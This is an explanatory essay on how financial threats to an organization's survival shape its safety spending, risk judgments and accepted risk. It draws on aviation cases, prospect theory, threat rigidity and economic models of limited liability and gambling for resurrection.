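# How financial threats to an organization's survival affect its judgments about safety

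## What survival pressure is and how it could reach a safety decision

Survival pressure is the belief among an organization's decision-makers that it may soon cease to exist for lack of money. People under this pressure still have to make decisions about safety. An airline has to decide each morning which aircraft are fit to fly, a drug developer has to decide whether its trial results justify going on, a bank has to decide whether a borrower is likely to repay, and an AI company has to decide whether a new model is ready for release. Executives and journalists often call such a threat "existential", which here refers to the organization's survival, not humanity's.

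People have long thought that a threat to an organization's survival makes it less careful. In 1972 the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, suggested that the finances of air taxi and commuter carriers were very closely related to how safely they flew. In *Oversight of Air Carriers Experiencing Financial Difficulty* (2008), Groff, a researcher at the NTSB, thought the link intuitively plausible but found a lack of data tying financial indicators to safety risk. Part of the problem is that "financial pressure" covers several different conditions, and "safety" covers several different things that a firm might change.

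### Distress, poor results and rivalry

A firm is in financial distress when it may be unable to pay what it owes or to keep operating. Distress depends on cash and obligations, so a firm with a sound business can fall into it. The textbook chapter *Restructuring and Bankruptcy* describes Massey Ferguson, a maker of farm machinery with profitable operations and much more debt than its competitors. In an economic downturn, the company could not pay its debts and had to restructure. It never recovered its market position and eventually sold its operations.

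A merely disappointing result is much more common. Organization theorists call the result a firm treats as satisfactory its aspiration level. According to *Signposts for Problemistic Search* (Zeijen, Romagnoli and Marengo, 2025), firms set this level by weighing their own past results and those of their peers. A company that earned 12% last year and 9% this year may therefore fall below its aspiration level even with enough money in the bank to last for decades. It can also fall below that level when its own results haven't changed, if its rivals have a very good year.

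Ordinary profit-seeking needs neither condition. A comfortable firm that meets all its targets may still skimp on maintenance, because its owners keep the saving.

Competition is harder to separate from survival pressure, since one often leads to the other. In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen argued that an aggressive, competitive environment turns decision-makers toward short-term financial and survival criteria and away from long-term ones such as safety. He pictured work as movement within a space bounded by economic failure, unacceptable workload and the limit of safe performance. Managers push for efficiency, workers look for the way that takes least effort, and together they move the work toward the safety limit. A steady demand for lower costs is enough to cause this, even in a rich firm. If struggling firms in a competitive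 industry are careless about safety, the cause may therefore be competition rather than a shortage of money.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which oversees US airlines, has had to make this distinction in practice. Its guidance for inspectors, as Groff describes it, classifies stronger competition on key routes as a "stressor", an event that may increase the pressure on a carrier. It classifies unpaid bills and bankruptcy as "lagging indicators", which an inspector can detect only once the carrier's finances are already out of balance. The distinction would also show if a benefactor agreed to pay all of a firm's bills for five years. The firm would no longer be under survival pressure, but it would still have rivals and want to beat them.

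Studies often fail to separate these conditions, mostly because researchers can observe a firm's accounts but not its managers' fears. The same low profit figure may represent a missed target in one study and looming failure in another. Even careful definitions of distress overlap with poor results. For example, Gupta and Chaudhry (2018), in *Financial Distress and Tail Risk*, proposed a definition that depends on a firm's earnings, financial expenses, market value and operating cash flow. This definition may work well for identifying firms close to bankruptcy, but it is less useful for testing whether managers respond to the danger of bankruptcy or just to bad earnings, because bad earnings are part of the definition.

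According to Wiseman and Bromiley (1996), in *Toward a Model of Risk in Declining Organizations*, researchers who study decline hold that declining organizations cut back on risky activities such as innovation, while those who study risk hold that poor performers often take more risks than other firms. Audia and Greve (2006), in *Less Likely to Fail*, pointed out that most of the evidence for caution came from organizations close to failure, so little could be learned from it about firms that were doing badly but were not close to failure.

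*Motivation and Ability* (Ref, Hu and colleagues, 2024) noted that empirical work had largely failed to separate wanting to take a risk from being able to take it. A firm with no money may want to build a new factory but be unable to pay for it. This distinction matters for safety because many of the risks studied in the management literature cost money at the start, whereas skipping an inspection saves it. A firm too poor to build the factory can still skip the inspection, so evidence that poor firms invest cautiously does not show that they operate safely.

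### Runway, slack and the survival point

The usual measure of how close a young, money-losing company is to failure is its runway, which is how long its cash will last at its present rate of spending. A firm with $30 million in the bank that spends $2.5 million a month more than it takes in has a runway of 12 months. If it saves $500,000 a month by cutting inspections, its runway grows to 15 months. Managers can therefore make the cash last longer by cutting safety spending, which is the simplest way a shortage of money can affect a safety decision. But runway is a rough measure. If the same firm has to repay a $25 million loan in month four, it will run out of money then, even with the inspection cuts.

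Regulators sometimes set a minimum of this sort. Under the rules Groff described in 2008, a new US airline had to prove that it could cover its start-up costs and a quarter of its first year's operating expenses. For established companies, an article from the American Bankruptcy Institute ranks liquidity (the cash a firm has or can quickly raise) as the best measure of whether a restructuring is near. Scores such as Altman's Z, which combine several accounting ratios, are more useful as early warnings.

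Slack means resources beyond what a firm needs to keep running, and the survival point is the level of resources below which it fails. Audia and Greve instead define the survival point as performance so poor that the organization fails, and they argue that a large stock of resources lowers it. The two definitions agree in substance, because a firm with large reserves can bear worse results, and for longer, before it runs out. The same bad year may therefore look like what Audia and Greve call a "repairable gap" to the managers of a large shipbuilder and like a step toward closure to those of a small one.

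Survival pressure is a belief, distinct from any of these quantities. Managers may feel sure of a rescue when their firm is nearly insolvent, or be terrified when it is solvent. US accounting rules require managers to put some of this belief in writing. Under an update to the rules on going concern (the assumption that a business will carry on), they must judge in every annual and interim period whether the organization will probably be unable to meet its obligations as they fall due. The Journal of Accountancy explains that they must look one year ahead from the date they issue the accounts. PCAOB's *AS 2415*, a standard from the US audit regulator, also makes auditors responsible for evaluating whether there is "substantial doubt" about the firm's survival for up to a year from the date of the accounts. These statements are valuable to researchers because they are dated and public, but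 managers have a reason to delay an admission that could frighten lenders and customers.

### Spending, judgment and accepted risk

Survival pressure could change at least three things: what a firm spends on safety, how dangerous it judges an action to be (its safety judgment), and how much danger it is willing to accept. People who say a struggling company "cut corners" may mean any of them.

In a hypothetical case, an airline inspector finds a faint line on a wing fitting that may be a crack. The engineers estimate a 1 in 10,000 chance that the fitting will fail before the next scheduled check. The airline's policy is to ground any aircraft when that chance exceeds 1 in 100,000, so the aircraft stays on the ground, and a night crew replaces the part by morning. The table gives this starting case and three variations, each with only one change. The figures are invented.

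| What changes | Repair capacity | Estimated chance of failure | Highest chance accepted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Night crew on call | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | Grounded overnight |
| Safety spending | No night crew | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | Grounded for a week |
| Safety judgment | Night crew on call | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | Flies |
| Accepted risk | Night crew on call | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | Flies |

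If only spending changes, the airline has dismissed its night crew to save money but remains as cautious as before, so it cancels a week of flights. If judgment changes, the engineers examine the same line, decide that it is a scratch in the paint, and send the aircraft off sincerely believing it is safe. If the airline accepts more risk, everyone understands the danger from the fitting, but management decides that the company cannot afford to lose the day's revenue and flies the aircraft anyway.

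The remedies differ too. More money would bring back the night crew, but it would not correct a mistaken reading of the fitting. For that, the airline would need a second opinion from someone with no stake in the answer. A second opinion would not help if management already knew the risk.

In a real airline the three would affect one another. An airline that pays for fewer inspections finds fewer lines on fittings, so its estimates of danger may stay low. Managers who have accepted a danger for some months may also come to think of it as small. Still, there is experimental evidence that people can change which risks they accept without changing how they judge those risks. Sokołowska (2006), in *Risk Perception and Acceptance*, gave 305 university students pairs of risky projects, told them what return they had to reach, and asked them which project was riskier and which they would choose.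 Changing the target changed their choices but not their ranking of the risks.

In a later experiment, reported in *Aspiracje a ocena ryzyka i wybór*, Sokołowska, Ducal and Chlebowska (2012) asked 72 employees of a high-tech firm to imagine they had won 100,000 złoty and to consider shares in three fictitious companies. Half of them needed a return of 10% to pay for an attractive trip abroad, and the other half needed 20%. On a scale from 0 to 7, the participants gave the three shares average risk ratings of 1.58, 4.19 and 5.00. The target affected which shares they chose but not how risky they rated them. The same pattern appeared among 93 bridge players choosing between a safe contract and a risky one.

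These results show that a demanding goal can make people accept more risk without perceiving less of it, but a failing airline might behave differently. The employees could see the risk in a chart of each share's price, whereas a faint line on a wing fitting leaves much more room for optimistic interpretation. The employees also stood to lose only an imaginary holiday if they missed the target.

Managers also may not keep anything like the two numbers in the table. In *Managerial Perspectives on Risk and Risk Taking*, March and Shapira (1987) compared how executives and decision theorists think about risk. They concluded that managers are "quite insensitive" to estimates of probability and pay close attention to critical performance targets. If that is right, an executive may approve a flight without forming an estimate that survival pressure could distort.

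### What conduct can show about belief

The aircraft flies in two rows of the table, and the flight log would be identical in both. An outsider with only the log could not tell whether the airline had misjudged the danger or accepted it. In economics, *Measuring Expectations* (Manski, 2004) makes the general point that the same choices may be consistent with many combinations of preferences and expectations. To find out what people expected, a researcher generally has to ask them or find something they wrote at the time.

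Accident counts also have limits as a measure of safety. As Groff noted, safety cannot be observed directly, accidents are too rare to give much statistical power, and a clean record does not prove that an operation is safe. Rasmussen explained the last point by noting that hazardous systems usually have several layers of defence, so one person's breach of a single layer has no visible effect. The breach becomes dangerous only in combination with others, often in departments where nobody knows about the first, and quite possibly nobody in the company ever judges the combined danger.

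Budgets are also hard to interpret. A rise in maintenance spending may mean that an airline is putting more emphasis on maintenance or, as Groff pointed out, that it is struggling to keep a fleet in poor condition flying.

In a real case similar to the example, a Chalk's Ocean Airways seaplane lost its right wing shortly after takeoff from Miami on December 19, 2005, and all 20 people on board died. The NTSB attributed the crash to fatigue cracks that the airline's maintenance program had failed to identify and properly repair, and to the FAA's failure to detect and correct the program's deficiencies. Groff adds that, under the FAA's own guidance, Chalk's financial position and staff turnover were reasons to monitor it more closely before the crash. The finding about the cracks does not show whether the airline had too little money for inspections, somebody misread what the mechanics saw,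 or somebody knew about the danger and tolerated it.

Theories conflict about which of these to expect. According to prospect theory, people tend to gamble to avoid a loss, while according to the threat-rigidity hypothesis, people under threat use less information and fall back on familiar responses. Economists have also modelled firms whose owners deliberately take a dangerous bet because others would bear much of the loss.

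Experiments can test such ideas most cleanly, because a researcher can hold the danger constant and ask for an estimate as well as a choice, but they seldom put anything like a company at stake. Interviews reach real managers, who may remember their reasons as better than they were. Statistical studies of airlines, banks and drug developers cover many firms over many years and can show whether financial trouble and risky conduct go together. They are less able to show that one causes the other, because bad management can produce both. Natural experiments, in which an outside event changes a firm's finances for reasons unrelated to its safety, come closer to isolating the effect of money, but they usually measure only its effect on conduct. The best evidence of what people believed often comes from accident investigations, which include memos and testimony about what people knew and when.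 However, investigators mostly study disasters, and rarely study firms in similar financial trouble that avoided one. AI labs have a short record, and their shortages of money have come during intense competition.

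## Psychological and organizational theories of behaviour under threat

Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, is much of the reason for expecting a failing company to gamble. Kahneman and Tversky proposed that people judge each outcome of a gamble as a gain or a loss from a reference point, often what they have now. Economists had usually assumed that people judge a gamble by how much wealth it might leave them with. In their theory, Kahneman and Tversky also proposed that a loss affects people more than a gain of the same size. Each further dollar gained or lost matters a little less than the one before, so losing $200 feels less than twice as bad as losing $100.

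Tversky and Kahneman (1992) later put numbers on these ideas. They recruited 25 graduate students with no special training in decision theory and had them choose between gambles and sure amounts of money in three one-hour sessions. They then fitted a curve to each student's choices. The median figures give these values for gaining or losing *x* dollars:

- value of a gain = *x*^0.88
- value of a loss = −2.25 × *x*^0.88

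The exponent of 0.88 flattens the curve as the amounts grow, and 2.25 is the extra weight on losses.

Suppose someone has to choose between a certain loss of $50 and an even chance of losing either $100 or nothing. The certain loss scores about −70. Losing $100 scores about −129, so an even chance of losing it scores about −65. The gamble therefore looks better, although both options cost $50 on average. This happens because the curve flattens as losses grow; the extra weight on losses applies equally to both options, so it doesn't affect which one looks better.

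Moving the reference point reverses the choice. If the same person doesn't yet think of the $100 as theirs, getting $50 for certain is a gain that scores about 31. An even chance of getting the whole $100 scores about 29, so the certain $50 looks better. In a company, managers who have already counted on next quarter's sales will feel a delay as a loss, and should be more willing to take a risk to get those sales than managers who see them as a bonus.

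These scores leave out probability weighting, the part of prospect theory that describes how people treat probabilities. Without it, the theory predicts that people will always prefer a gamble to a certain loss of the same average size, but the students did not always do so. The table gives the median sure loss that they treated as equivalent to various chances of losing $200.

| Chance of losing $200 | Average loss | Sure loss the students treated as equivalent |
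|---|---|---|
| 1% | $2 | $3 |
| 10% | $20 | $23 |
| 50% | $100 | $89 |
| 90% | $180 | $155 |
| 99% | $198 | $190 |

The students were therefore cautious about unlikely losses but took risks with likely ones. They would have paid slightly more than $20, the average loss, to avoid a 10% chance of losing $200, as people do when they buy insurance. But they would have refused to pay $160 to avoid a 90% chance of losing $200, even though that gamble would cost them $180 on average.

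This matters for safety because most accidents are unlikely. Suppose a company plans to ship a new electric bicycle battery in March, but in February two of the 200 batteries on test overheat. A three-month delay for a redesign would cost $20 million for certain, while shipping on time would carry a 10% chance of a recall costing $200 million. The simple scores favour shipping. But if managers treated millions as the students treated dollars, the risk of a recall would seem as bad as a sure loss of $23 million, and they would choose the delay.

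The prediction changes if the company is nearly out of cash. Suppose carrying on alone would give it a 10% chance of recovering and a 90% chance of failing and costing its owners $200 million. A richer rival, which could afford the redesign, offers to buy the company at a price that fixes the owners' loss at $170 million. The sale is better on average, but the table suggests that the owners would turn it down, because the gamble feels to them only as bad as a sure loss of $155 million. Limited liability, the rule that owners can lose no more than they invested, might also lead them to refuse, but prospect theory predicts a refusal even if they would bear the whole loss themselves.

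Prospect theory is less useful for explaining how managers interpret bad safety news, because it describes what people do with probabilities they already have. It is more about which risks people accept than how they judge safety. Still, Tversky and Kahneman argued that a change in probability has more effect near 0% or 100% than in the middle of the range. A first report that raises the estimated chance of a battery fire from zero to 10% should therefore alarm managers more than a later one that raises it from 30% to 40%. They made no firm prediction for very small probabilities, which people may greatly overweight or ignore. Many safety decisions involve probabilities this small, such as a 1 in 10,000 chance that a part will fail.

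### Targets and the search for remedies

Before prospect theory appeared, Richard Cyert and James March argued in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963) that managers compare results with an aspiration level and treat anything below it as a problem. Audia and Greve describe how researchers later combined the two theories. In both, people sort outcomes into successes and failures around a reference point, and they want to repair a failure more than they want to extend a success. The main difference is that the reference point is the status quo in prospect theory and the aspiration level in Cyert and March's theory.

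Cyert and March argue that a shortfall sets off a search for a remedy. Managers look first near the symptom and near what the company already does. If sales are down, for example, they look at the sales department. If they find nothing there, they search more widely and may turn to parts of the organization in a weak position to resist. They stop once they find an acceptable remedy, rather than looking for the best one. Cyert and March also noticed that people with a favourite project, such as cutting costs in somebody else's department, look for a crisis to justify it.

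Under this theory, managers can take more risks without coming to like danger. George, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2006) argue in *Cognitive Underpinnings of Institutional Persistence and Change* that the prospect of a loss makes people search beyond familiar solutions, and that unfamiliar ones tend to be riskier. That may be true of new products or markets, but many ways of saving money on safety are familiar and easy to find. Managers who need to recover three weeks, for example, can cut them from the test schedule.

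Suppose the battery company must ship in March to meet its quarterly sales target. The theory predicts that managers will treat the delay as a gap to close. They may ask whether the engineers can run two tests at once, or whether a warning label would be enough for now. If the label seems acceptable, they stop searching, even if another week's work would have found a safer cell from a different supplier. The safety department is in a weak position because the fires it has prevented don't appear in the company's accounts. An executive who has long thought the tests excessive now has a reason to shorten them.

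If the company were above its sales target, the same managers would be under less pressure to avoid the delay and would probably have the slack to pay for it. They might also be less curious, because if problems drive search, as the theory holds, a successful company has little reason to look for trouble that hasn't yet affected its results.

How the company handles the two overheated batteries depends on whether it also has a safety target. If it tracks the share of batteries that overheat and expects none, two failures in 200 miss that target, and somebody will start looking for the cause. If it tracks only sales, the same failures are mainly an obstacle to meeting the sales target. Cyert and March thought that organizations cope with conflicting goals partly by attending to them at different times, so even a company with both targets may put the safety one aside until the quarter is over.

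### Threat rigidity

A rival theory predicts that people in danger will do more of what they already do. In *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior*, Staw, Sandelands and Dutton (1981) argued that individuals, groups and organizations respond to a threat in similar ways: they take in less information, control passes to fewer people, and they fall back on the response they know best. They defined a threat as an external event or circumstance in which people see harm coming to their vital interests. Amabile and Conti (1999), who studied a company that was cutting jobs, thought this definition clearly applied to most organizations that cut jobs. It would easily cover an organization that may run out of money.

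A threat first affects individuals, causing stress and anxiety. People under stress attend to fewer things and rely more on what they already expect to see. They then respond in the way they have practised most, which psychologists call the dominant response. An engineer at the battery company may have seen a dozen false alarms from a faulty temperature sensor. If she is also afraid of losing her job, the theory predicts that she will blame the sensor for the next alarm rather than take the battery apart.

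A threat's effect on a group depends on what its members blame for it. If they blame something outside the group and think they can overcome the threat, they draw together. They support their leader, press one another to agree, and ignore or play down dissenting views. This closely resembles groupthink, the psychologist Irving Janis's term for the way close-knit groups suppress doubts for the sake of agreement. Staw and colleagues pointed out that all the cases Janis used to build his theory involved an external threat. They suggested that the threat, rather than the group's closeness, may have started the process, and cited an experiment in which making a group more cohesive did not lead to the worse decisions Janis had predicted.

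The prediction reverses if members blame the threat on the group's own faults or don't expect to succeed. They become less united, their leader's position weakens, and they begin to disagree openly. Open disagreement may therefore decrease at a company whose investors have stopped funding the whole industry, but increase at one whose investors have lost faith in its chief executive.

A threatened organization passes information through fewer channels and moves decisions up the hierarchy. Managers tighten budgets and insist on standard procedures. In the battery company, a decision that the head of testing would normally make might go to the chief executive, who has never seen the test bench and relies on a two-line summary. The individual and organizational effects would then reinforce each other, because the person deciding is both more anxious and further from the evidence.

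Staw and colleagues thought rigidity could help an organization survive when conditions change only gradually, because a response that worked before may still be right. A company that gets through a cash shortage every winter by chasing unpaid invoices should probably chase them again this winter. When conditions change radically, the researchers expected rigidity to make failure more likely, because what people have learned no longer applies. If the new battery uses a chemistry that fails in an unfamiliar way, the engineer's experience with faulty sensors will mislead her.

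The evidence behind the theory was uneven from the beginning. Staw and colleagues collected no new data, and most of their evidence about individuals came from experiments of the 1940s and 1950s. They acknowledged that their conclusions were more speculative than they would have liked because the studies they combined used overlapping but different ideas of threat and control. Any resemblance between a frightened person and a company with worried managers does not prove that the same process is at work in both.

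Later researchers have done less to fix this than the theory's popularity might suggest. In *Old Habits Die Hard* (*Journal of Management*, 2025), DeBode, Mazzei and colleagues reviewed more than four decades of work and found that researchers had often strayed from the theory's assumptions and core arguments, and had developed it only to a limited extent. They asked future researchers to clarify which threats produce rigidity and under what conditions, and to follow the effects over time and across levels. It is therefore not settled whether a shortage of money is the kind of threat that produces rigidity. Anyone who cites the theory to explain why a struggling company ignored a warning should also check whom the staff blamed for the company's troubles and whether they expected it to survive.

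Some threatened companies seem to innovate rather than become rigid. In *Threat Rigidity or Threat Action?*, Furr and Snow examined the whole carburetor industry over twenty years in which a new technology threatened to replace its product. They argued that the incumbent firms innovated and recombined what they had, and that this led to an unexpected burst of better performance. This "last gasp" could defeat the new technology or give the incumbents false hope. But a company that runs out of cash may have only a few months to respond, rather than the few years it may have against a rival technology.

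### Why rigidity is not the same as caution

A company that responds to a threat by falling back on familiar actions can still endanger its customers. Management researchers often treat threat rigidity as a form of risk aversion, but the risks they mean are risks to the company. In the version Audia and Greve describe, anxious managers avoid risk because they fail to think of risky alternatives. George and colleagues similarly associate following accepted practice with low risk and departing from it with high risk.

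Threat rigidity predicts that the company will do whatever it normally does when deciding whether to delay the battery. It will hold the battery back if it has always held back products after failed tests, and it will ship in March if it has always shipped on the announced date and dealt with complaints afterwards. In the second case, delay is the unfamiliar choice, because somebody would have to question the plan, find new suppliers and explain the change to customers. A researcher who measured caution by counting new ventures would call this company cautious, even though it was shipping a battery that could catch fire.

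Threat rigidity also predicts much more clearly than prospect theory how an organization will respond to bad safety news. If staff blame an outside cause for the company's troubles and believe that the March launch will save it, they will tend to ignore the tester who doubts the battery. She may also hesitate to speak, since her colleagues will see her doubts as disloyal at the worst possible time. Having heard little to the contrary, the managers may sincerely conclude that the battery is safe, which would change their judgment of its safety but not how much risk they are willing to accept.

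If people blame the company's own leaders, or no longer believe in the launch, the tester's team is more likely to listen to her. The decision may still be no safer, because the theory also predicts weaker leadership and looser control. Several people may know about the overheating while nobody has enough authority to stop the shipment.

Plotnick, Turoff and Van Den Eede (2009), in *Reexamining threat rigidity*, thought that organizations could counteract the effect by adopting the principles of high-reliability organizations, which run hazardous operations with very few accidents, and crew resource management, which trains flight crews to share information and question a captain's decision. Both would make speaking up part of the routine. If people under threat fall back on what they have practised most, this approach is sensible, because a crew that has practised questioning the captain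 would continue to do so under threat. The organization would have to establish these practices before it runs short of money.

### Reconciling the two predictions

George and colleagues wrote that prospect theory seems to directly contradict threat rigidity. De Schryver describes a persistent debate over when organizations learn anything new, between supporters of threat rigidity and supporters of Cyert and March's theory.

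Some of the conflict disappears when we separate choosing between options from thinking of them. Prospect theory describes how people choose between given options, whereas threat rigidity is largely about how few options people notice. Managers at the battery company might be too anxious to consider a partial launch, a loan against their patents or a replacement cell. They would then see only two options, shipping in March or closing the company, and would gamble on shipping. This would fit both theories, because the managers would consider few options and choose the risky one.

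#### Attention to the target or to survival

March and Zur Shapira proposed a different solution in 1992, that managers switch their attention between two reference points, the aspiration level and the survival point. Managers watching the aspiration level take more risk the further they fall below it, while those watching the survival point take less risk as they approach it. Ross (2021), in *Aspirations or survival*, summarizes the idea as risk-taking that depends on which point decision-makers focus on and on their resources relative to that point.

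March and Shapira considered several rules for what makes managers shift their attention between their performance target and the survival point, the level at which the company would fail. Audia and Greve proposed that managers watch whichever is closer. Suppose a large company and a small one both aim for a 10% return and earn 5%. The large company would fail only at −20%, so its managers watch the target, which is much closer. The small company would fail at 3%, so it is two points from failure and five from its target, and its managers watch the survival point. If both returns slip to 4%, the large company should take more risk and the small one less.

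The rule also predicts a turning point within a single company. As the small company's return falls from 10%, its managers should at first take increasing risks to get back to the target. At 6.5%, halfway between the two points, their attention should shift to survival, and they should become more cautious as the return falls further. A study that fitted one straight line to the whole decline could miss both effects, because they would partly cancel out.

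Audia and Greve distinguish two reasons for caution near the survival point. One is threat rigidity, in which managers can't think of anything risky to try. The other is the need for security. The psychologist Lola Lopes argued that most people have a strong need for security and want to avoid bad outcomes, and such managers may see the risky options but deliberately reject them. An outside adviser with new ideas could help managers who can't think of any, but would have less effect on those who have already considered and rejected them.

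The caution that March and Shapira's model describes in companies close to failure protects the company, but not necessarily its customers. Suppose the battery maker has four months of cash and would have a 20% chance of surviving a delay, but a 70% chance of surviving if it ships on schedule, even allowing for a possible recall. A manager who thinks only about survival will ship. If the company had five years of cash, it could easily afford the delay but a recall might destroy it, so the same concern for survival would favour waiting. To predict what a threatened company will do, we need to know whether its managers think the delay or the accident is more likely to destroy it.

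The same reasoning applies to bad news. A manager focused on the sales target will probably see a test report of overheated batteries as a scheduling problem. One focused on the bank balance may not look at the report at all unless somebody explains that a fire could bankrupt the company. That explanation would get attention quickly, but it relies on the manager's fear for the company, so it might fail if customers would suffer most of the harm.

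#### Known risks and lost control

William Ocasio addressed the conflict in a working paper, *The structuring of organizational attention and the enactment of economic adversity*, and in a 1995 article. As George and colleagues quote the article, prospect theory deals with "objectively risky but well-specified alternatives", while threat rigidity concerns alternatives whose probabilities people don't know. On this view, the battery company would be more willing to gamble if its engineers could put the chance of a recall at 10%. If nobody knew why the batteries overheated, managers would fall back on routine. A good risk estimate could therefore make a dangerous launch easier to approve.

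George and colleagues built on this by distinguishing between losing resources and losing control. They argued that managers who expect to lose money or other resources will try something new, as prospect theory predicts, whereas those who expect to lose control will follow accepted practice, as threat rigidity predicts. Their examples include a university that adopted new budgeting practices when it stood to lose funding, and a group of activist organizations that adopted conventional structures and procedures to keep control. They also noted that when loss and uncertainty are extreme, prospect theory's predictions resemble those of threat rigidity, so managers would become rigid rather than gamble.

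In the case of the delay, the theories predict that managers who see the cash shortage as a $20 million loss will look for an unusual way out, perhaps a risky launch or an unusual loan to pay for a redesign. Managers who fear that the bank will take over are predicted to keep to the plan it has already approved. If that plan includes a March launch, both groups may ship, and an outsider would have trouble telling which theory was right.

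A shortage of money usually threatens resources and control together. A company that can't pay its lenders loses money and may also have to let them decide what happens next. George and colleagues reported that managers' ratings of the two kinds of threat correlated at only 0.50 to 0.56 in earlier studies, so managers can tell them apart at least some of the time. But a researcher who learns how managers saw the threat only after they acted could make the theory fit almost any outcome. Asking managers before they act would test the theory much better.

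George and colleagues expected managers who are unsure which kind of threat they face to respond to both at once, by separating their substantive actions from their symbolic ones. They were writing about an organization's legitimacy, meaning its acceptance by outsiders, but the idea also applies to bad safety news. The battery company might set up a safety committee that looks like those of its respected competitors, while quietly changing how its engineers decide that a battery has passed. Or it might announce a bold new approach to safety and keep the old tests. In both cases, the public response would not reliably show how the company tests its batteries.

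#### More money, same routines

Clark Gilbert reached a different conclusion in 2005 by studying how newspapers responded to the internet. The newspapers faced what management researchers call discontinuous change, the arrival of a new way of creating and capturing value. ESCP's *Overcoming organizational inertia when a paradigm change is necessary* gives digital photography and online bookselling as examples. Gilbert found that a strong sense of threat persuaded newspapers to invest in online publishing after previously holding back, but it also made their routines more rigid. Senior managers took closer control, staff experimented less, and the new websites looked much like the printed paper.

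Gilbert's distinction means that a threatened organization can invest heavily while its routines stay rigid. The battery company might double its spending on the new product and hire 20 more engineers, but keep the same launch date and test procedure. It might also give the safety team a larger budget, but still send the team's reports through a sales director who has always softened them. The team would then report more problems, but managers would be no more likely to act on them.

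The newspapers still had money to commit, however. Managers at a battery maker with four months of cash may be just as frightened but have nothing left to spend. In that case, Gilbert's findings suggest that the company's routines would become more rigid but its investment would not increase.

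## Economic models of a firm close to failure

A company close to failure may accept more danger even if nobody in it is frightened, biased or stuck in a routine. Economists have shown this with models in which decision-makers know the true odds and choose whatever is best for the firm's owners. A shortage of money changes what the owners stand to lose, so a danger they would once have refused can become worth accepting.

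### Losses that fall on lenders

Limited liability caps what a firm's owners can lose, which tempts those with little of their own money in it to gamble. Jensen and Meckling (1976) explained this in *Agency costs and the theory of the firm* with the example of an entrepreneur who has put in $10,000 and wants to borrow $100 million. He would have a strong incentive to choose investments that would probably fail but would pay a lot if they succeeded, because he would keep most of the gains and his lenders would bear most of the losses. Economists call this risk-shifting. When a failing firm does it in the hope of saving itself, they often call it gambling for resurrection.

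Berg and Heider (2024) give a small example in *Leverage and Risk-Taking in a Dynamic Model*. An owner puts 10 into a project that costs 80 and borrows the other 70. A safe project returns exactly 80, which leaves her with 10 after she repays the loan. A risky project returns either 100 or 60, with equal chances. She keeps 30 if it returns 100 and nothing if it returns 60, because the lenders take everything. The risky project is therefore worth 15 to her on average, although its average return is also 80.

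She would even choose a risky project that was worse on average. If it returned 96 or 56, she would keep 26 or nothing, and her average of 13 would be more than the 10 she would keep from the safe project. But if she had put in 40 and borrowed only 40, the same risky project would leave her with 56 or 16, an average of 36. She would turn it down because the safe project would leave her with 40. An owner whose stake has shrunk from 40 to 10 after a run of losses may therefore start taking bets that she used to refuse.

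Lenders can anticipate this. In Berg and Heider's example, the lenders demand 90 instead of 70, partly because a bankruptcy would cost 10. The owner's average falls to 5, so she would gain by promising to choose the safe project if she could make the lenders believe her. Anticipating the danger protects only people who can set their terms to account for it. A bank that fixed its interest rate when the company was healthy may be unable to raise it later, and a family living next to the factory never agreed to any terms.

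Golbe (1981), in *The Effects of Imminent Bankruptcy on Stockholder Risk Preferences and Behavior*, showed that shareholders who dislike risk in their own returns may still want the firm to take risks. Bankruptcy limits their losses, so wider swings in the firm's results can raise their average return without adding to their risk. Prospect theory also predicts gambling near failure, but its explanation is how people feel about losses.

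### Harm that a firm cannot pay for

Even a firm without debts can push losses onto other people. Lawyers call someone "judgment proof" if they can't pay the damages they owe. Shavell (1986) pointed out in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that a person with $30,000 will treat an accident that makes them liable for $100,000 just like one that makes them liable for $30,000. Similarly, a power company with $100 million in assets may build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars of harm and spend too little on making it safe.

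Suppose a chemical plant could have a $1 billion accident, and extra care by its managers, at a cost equivalent to $10 million, would cut the chance from 3% to 1%. An owner who could pay the full damages would save $20 million on average by taking this care. An owner with only $200 million could lose no more than that, so the same care would save $4 million on average, less than it costs. The break-even point is $500 million in assets. If the owner's assets fall from $600 million to $400 million in a bad year, the owner no longer has a financial reason to take this care, although an accident would hurt just as many people.

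These figures assume strict liability, under which a firm pays for any harm it causes. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took too little care. If the law requires the extra care, taking it removes the owner's entire 3% chance of losing everything, so it is worthwhile for any owner with more than about $333 million. For this reason, Shavell concluded that the problem is milder under negligence, but he assumed that care takes effort rather than money. A later paper, *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, found that strict liability produces more care than negligence if care costs money, as an inspection or a redesign usually does.

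Insurance could restore the incentive, but people with few assets have less reason to buy it. If the person with $30,000 bought $100,000 of cover, 70% of the premium would cover losses they would never have had to pay. Governments can make insurance compulsory or require a minimum level of assets, and some make oil producers post a bond before they drill. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) warned that such rules may shut out some firms that ought to operate. Compulsory insurance can also make firms less careful if the insurer can't see how much care they take. An insurer can check whether a plant has installed a safety valve much more easily than it can check whether the plant has trained its operators well.

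### Betting everything to reach a target

A person may also have good reason to gamble when nobody else would bear the loss. *How to Gamble If You Must* (Chen, Grigorescu and Shepp, 2009) retells a story by the mathematicians Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage about a debtor whom the mafia will kill unless he repays everything he owes. He has some of the money and is in a casino where every bet loses on average. Dubins and Savage proved that he can do no better than bold play, staking all he has each time, or just enough to reach the target if that is less.

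Suppose he has 50 units, needs 100, and has a 45% chance of winning each even bet. If he stakes everything at once, he succeeds 45% of the time. Siegrist, in *How to Gamble If You Must*, gives a formula for someone who stakes one unit at a time:

chance of success = ((*q*/*p*)^*x* − 1) / ((*q*/*p*)^*a* − 1)

Here *p* is the chance of winning a bet, *q* is the chance of losing it, *x* is the starting amount and *a* is the target. With these numbers, the cautious gambler has about a 0.004% chance of reaching the target, or 1 in 23,000. Betting ten units at a time would raise his chance to about 27%.

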